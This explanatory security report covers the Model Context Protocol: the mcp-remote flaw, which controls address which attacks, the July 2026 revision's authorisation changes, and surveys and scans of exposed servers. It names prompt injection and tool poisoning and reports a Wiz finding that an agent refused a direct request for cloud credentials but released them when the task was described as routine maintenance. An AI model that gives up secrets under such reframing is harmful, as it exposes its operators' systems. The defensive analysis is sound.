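The figure probably comes from Docker. A headline in its article uses almost the same words as Bhatt, but the text below it reports more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote. That doesn't show how many people were compromised, because one developer may download a package many times, and a user who connected only to trustworthy servers over encrypted connections would not have been exposed to the attack. Docker's article doesn't identify any victims.

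The CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) includes a CISA assessment that lists exploitation as "none". CISA made that assessment on 9 July 2025, the day the flaw became public, so it doesn't rule out later attacks. Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514*, a page that collects social media posts about the flaw, includes an August 2026 post claiming that attackers were exploiting it. The post gives no number of victims and is not independent confirmation. The flaw was serious enough to justify an immediate update, but the 437,000 figure is best read as a count of downloads.

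### Which control addresses which attack?

The table shows the main effect of each control when it works as intended. Any of them can fail, and output filters and human approval often do. Patching prevents only attacks on flaws that already have a fix.

| Attack | Parameter validation | Sandboxing | Output filtering | Human approval | Logging | Patching, inventory and scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
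| Prompt injection | Does not address | Limits damage | Prevents | Prevents | Detects | Does not address |
| Tool poisoning | Does not address | Limits damage | Does not address | Prevents | Detects | Does not address |
| Change after approval | Does not address | Limits damage | Does not address | Prevents | Detects | Detects |
| Confused deputy | Does not address | Limits damage | Does not address | Prevents | Detects | Does not address |
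| Name collision | Does not address | Limits damage | Does not address | Does not address | Detects | Detects |
| Stolen or replayed credentials and messages | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Detects | Does not address |
| Altered messages | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Detects | Does not address |
| Code flaws | Prevents | Limits damage | Does not address | Does not address | Detects | Prevents |

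## Have the protocol and its users caught up with the guidance?

The protocol has caught up with part of the official guidance, but many deployments lag behind the protocol. The NSA's sheet describes MCP as it stood in November 2025. The revision of 28 July 2026 removes protocol-level sessions, stops servers from prompting users at will and tightens authorisation. It leaves approvals, token lifetimes and message signing to developers. Scans in spring and summer 2026 still found thousands of servers that listed their tools to anyone who connected.

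The revision was probably not a response to the NSA. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers locked the release candidate on 21 May, one day after the agency released its sheet.

### What the July revision changes

Under the November revision, a client opened each connection with a handshake. A server could then assign a session ID, which the client sent with every later request. The NSA objected that MCP did not define how to tie a session to an identity, and warned that an attacker who hijacked a session could impersonate the client. The July revision removes both the handshake and the session ID, according to the official changelog, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). An attacker therefore has no protocol-level session to steal. Vaswani (2026), in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that session IDs were already optional, so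 removing them helps only where a server used them.

A server that needs to remember something between calls now creates an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The maintainers' example is a `basket_id` for a shopping basket. Handles can bring the old problem back if the server doesn't check who is using them. If the city office's ticket tracker issued a handle for a half-written reply and accepted it from any caller, somebody who found the handle in a log could open the draft. The developer therefore has to check on every call that the handle belongs to the caller. The model can also read the handle, which the maintainers consider an advantage because the model can then use one tool's handle with another tool. But an attacker could also plant an instruction for the model to reveal the handle.

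The NSA also complained that MCP reverses a familiar pattern by letting servers make requests of clients. Under the July revision, a server may do this only while it is processing a request from that client. Earlier versions only recommended this limit. The server replies with a list of what it needs, such as a confirmation from the city office's employee, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. A malicious server can still put a misleading question in its reply to any call, so the host should show which server sent the question.

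This mechanism could also make approvals easier to build. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says the company's server previously could not easily ask users questions because it keeps no sessions. He expects its tools to ask for confirmation before a query deletes data. That protects users of a carefully built server, but it does not address the NSA's complaint that a trusted server can change without new approval, because a server that has turned malicious would not request confirmation.

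### How the authorisation rules have changed

MCP began with no required authentication and added most of its current rules within about a year. The entries up to 2025 in this table follow Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, and the last comes from the changelog:

| Revision | Main change to authorisation |
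|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authentication required |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for remote servers that use authorisation; clients must protect the login code with a one-time secret |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must name the server they want a token for, and servers must check that a token was meant for them |
| 25 November 2025 | Clients should preferably identify themselves with a published metadata document |
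| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check the authorisation server's identity if the reply contains it, and may not reuse their credentials with another one; automatic registration becomes deprecated |

Automatic registration, which OAuth calls dynamic client registration, lets a client send its details to an authorisation server and receive an identifier immediately. It suits MCP because an authorisation server can't have a record of every chat assistant and code editor in advance. But it also lets an attacker register a client. Under the preferred method, the client's developer publishes its details at a web address instead, so the authorisation server can check which site they come from.

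The check on the authorisation server's identity will become stricter. The maintainers say that a future version will expect clients to reject replies that leave the identity out.

### What the revision leaves to developers

The changelog contains no message signature and no rule that a host must ask again when a server's tools change. Several other complaints get a partial answer:

| NSA complaint | What the July revision does | What developers or operators still have to do |
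|---|---|---|
| Components can handle data without access control | Keeps authorisation optional | Require credentials and define what each role may do |
| Trusted servers can change without new approval | Adds no approval rule | Compare tool definitions and ask again after a change |
| MCP does not govern how long tokens last or how to revoke them | Explains how to request refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens | Set lifetimes and revoke tokens |
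| MCP can't detect altered messages | Adds no signature | Sign messages, and protect any state that the client returns |
| Audit logs are poor or missing | Standardises the identifiers that link related log entries | Record the calls and keep the logs |
| Complex requests can exhaust a server | Lets gateways limit traffic by tool name, and advises limits on schema checks | Choose and enforce the limits |
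| Repeating an operation may repeat its effect | Requires clients to resend lost requests under a new ID | Recognise repeated operations |

The last change could make the problem worse. Previously, a client that lost its connection could ask the server to resend the missing messages, if the server supported this. The July revision removes that feature, so the client has to send the request again. The second request has a new ID, so the city office's email server could treat it as new and email the resident twice. To prevent this, the developer would have to add an identifier that stays the same across retries.

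Logging improves more clearly. The July revision deprecates MCP's own logging feature and directs developers of remote servers to OpenTelemetry, a widely used format for monitoring data. The host, the MCP server and any service behind it can attach the same trace identifier to their log entries, so an investigator could follow the lookup of record 2291 from the assistant to the database. But the identifier only links the entries, so somebody still has to configure each system to record the arguments.

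The revision also creates duties that the NSA's sheet did not cover. Servers must now label lists and resources "public" or "private", which determines whether shared caches may reuse them for other users. If the city office offered its records as resources and a developer labelled them "public" by mistake, a gateway could give one resident's record to an employee not entitled to see it.

The deprecation of sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model, creates another duty for server builders. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* notes that they will have to arrange and pay for their own access to a model. Many will have one more secret key to store.

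### How long older versions will last

Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months, so sampling, the old logging feature and automatic registration should last until at least 28 July 2027. Removing sampling or logging after that would require a separate proposal. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026) sets this lifecycle for individual features, not whole versions of the protocol.

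A server built for the November revision can stay in service as long as its clients support that revision. The project's release note, reproduced on a page titled *MCP*, says the earlier version may remain in use "for an undetermined amount of time". If a later version of the specification drops automatic registration, servers that already offer it can continue to do so.

The SDKs for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version on release day. The maintainers expect migration to take some work, especially for servers that relied on session IDs. Host applications need updating too. On release day, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) described support across Claude products as still "being rolled out".

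### What Astrix's survey measured

The most widely cited figures on MCP credentials come from Astrix Security, one of the companies that helped write the Center for Internet Security's guide. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 88% of servers need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. Maryland's card appears to use the same survey.

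Skverer's team found 5,205 repositories on GitHub, downloaded each one's README file (the introduction a developer writes for users), and had a language model classify the contents. They did not examine running servers. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, so the survey probably covers 3,600 to 3,800 servers rather than the 5,200 in its title.

Skverer himself doubts the 88% figure, because the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials. The model also labelled 26.4% of servers "unknown" because their READMEs mentioned credentials but didn't make the type clear. Static credentials, OAuth and unknown add up to about 88%. Among servers whose credential type the model could identify, roughly 86% used static credentials and 14% used OAuth. Static credentials could be even more common than the headline figure, or the unknown group could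 contain more OAuth.

A count of repositories is also a poor measure of use, because one repository may have no users while another runs on thousands of computers. The sample favours repositories that many GitHub users have starred, which may bring it closer to real use, but it doesn't include companies' private servers.

The survey mainly covers the credentials a server uses to reach another service, such as a GitHub token. It doesn't show whether the server requires its own callers to log in. A local server may need a static key for GitHub but have no reason to authenticate its single user. A remote server may store its key safely and still accept unauthenticated requests.

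Astrix released the survey alongside a free tool for storing keys and promoted its commercial product in the same article. This is a reason to treat the conclusions with caution, though Skverer discloses the method's weaknesses in unusual detail. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro, another security vendor, report that about 48% of the servers they reviewed recommend insecure ways of storing credentials. Trend Micro also sells a product that it recommends for the problem.

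### What internet scans found

Scans contact running servers, so they are better evidence of whether strangers can get in. Four studies used different methods:

- The internet-scanning company Censys built a probe that lists a server's tools but never runs them, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains.
- Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices and confirmed which ones ran MCP.
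- Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* examined servers in companies' cloud environments and called some of their tools.
- Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, gathered addresses from eleven sources and tested servers for security flaws.

| Study | When | Servers | Access without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 24–28 April 2026 | 12,520 services | All answered the probe; 11,379 offered at least one tool |
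| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% exposed their tools |
| Wiz | Undated | Exposed servers in cloud environments | About 70% listed their tools; about 42% returned real data |
| Padilla | 15–24 July 2026 | 640 servers over four runs | 106 of 464 in the third run exposed tools without any credential |

Padilla's share, 22.8%, is lower than Zhou and colleagues' 40.55%, but this doesn't show that security improved between May and July, because the two studies found their servers in different places and could test only those they could reach. Censys can't provide a share because its count would have left out any server that required a login for every request. Its total rose above 21,000 by 6 May, but the company had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase could come from finding servers that already existed.

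Padilla also found that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested in depth lacked OAuth, though these servers may still require a key or another credential. His method favoured this result because he confirmed a server only if it accepted an opening request without a login, and left out those that returned an authentication error. This would often have excluded properly configured OAuth servers, so the figure can't support a claim that nine in ten MCP servers lack OAuth.

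He also reports that 41.6% of the servers from his third run had disappeared three days later, and infers that developers deploy servers quickly without security review. Some may have been short-lived experiments, but others could have been temporarily offline or blocking his scanner.

An open server may be harmless. A public weather service may accept anyone by design, and a tool named `run_command` may do nothing. Censys found about 90 servers advertising tools with names like that, but suspects that many exposed servers are hobby projects, tests or decoys. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication, most were tests or demonstrations, but one that a company had meant to keep internal gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

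Wiz provides the strongest evidence of real exposure because its researchers called tools and examined the results. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance. Another contained an agent that refused a direct request for cloud credentials but returned them when the researchers described the task as routine maintenance. About 10% of exposed servers led to a sensitive system. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, does not state how many servers it tested, so readers can't judge how precise its percentages are.

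Wiz also reports that 80% of cloud environments contain MCP and that about one in six of those exposes a server. That would be about 13% of all the environments it examined.

### Do OAuth servers use it correctly?

Adopting OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, anyone could register a client and have login codes sent to any address. An attacker could use their own address, persuade a user to approve the client, and collect the login code.

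The one-time secret should make an intercepted code useless, but 81 of the 119 servers accepted requests without it or with a weaker form. An attacker who writes the request can ignore the specification's instruction that clients use the secret, so the authorisation server has to require it.

These 119 servers aren't a representative sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The researchers tested only servers with automatic registration and excluded 316 they couldn't reach because of strict company access controls, so the best-protected servers are likely to be missing. The results still support the July revision's decision to deprecate automatic registration, which Zhou and colleagues also recommend replacing with metadata documents. The results don't show how quickly servers will switch.

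### What the studies can't measure

The scans are less useful for determining which MCP version servers run. Wiz writes that nearly all the exposed servers it found negotiated the original 2024 version, whereas Censys found the March 2025 version on 89.4%. The difference may come from the scanners, because under the old handshake the client proposed a version and the server normally accepted any version it supported. Censys described the March 2025 version as current, although two newer versions existed, so its probe may have proposed that version. A server that accepts an old version may also support newer ones.

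None of the four scans shows how many organisations use approved registries, gateways or signed messages. An internet scan can't detect an allow list in an employee's code editor, and a private gateway may hide the servers behind it. Padilla's last run ended four days before the July revision came out, so it can't show whether anybody has adopted the new rules.

### Why adoption is slow

Many MCP servers were built when the protocol required no authentication. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers often implemented just enough of OAuth for clients to connect and left out the security checks. A server can work for its users without those checks, so nobody has an immediate reason to add them. If its maintainer has stopped working on it, as the NSA says is common, there may be nobody available to add them.

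Clients and authorisation servers also have to change together. If a server stops accepting automatic registration before its users' applications support metadata documents, those users can't connect. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers in Zhou and colleagues' scan, 1,118 advertised automatic registration. Many operators will probably keep it while some of their users depend on it.

Developers sometimes can't follow the guidance because another company's service doesn't support it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that some services don't support OAuth, so many MCP tools ask for an API key instead. The tool's developer can store that key more safely but can't turn it into a short-lived token with narrow scopes. Maryland's exception for read-only servers allows this limitation for a year at a time. Message signing also depends on other organisations, because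 it still lacks a common format.

The convenient way to set up a server leaves it open, and the developer has to do extra work to restrict access. Padilla notes that popular hosting platforms give a new server a public web address without requiring authentication. Wiz reports that most of the exposed servers it found required no login and had the credentials for the system they connected to built in.

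Employees can also set up servers without telling anyone. Censys found one, apparently on a personal laptop, that offered a full command line and access to the clipboard. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* describes developers who quickly install the personal assistant Clawdbot on rented servers without applying the right security settings. An organisation can't use its allow list to restrict a host it doesn't manage, which is why Maryland bans connections from unmanaged personal devices by default.

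The guidance also has to keep up with the protocol. Version 1.0 of the NSA's sheet discusses session IDs, which the protocol's July revision removed, so its readers need to apply the same care to handles and tokens. In the GitHub issue *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, imolloy called for the Coalition for Secure AI to review its paper for the same reason. An organisation may have to run old and new servers side by side for years, and would then need the advice for both.
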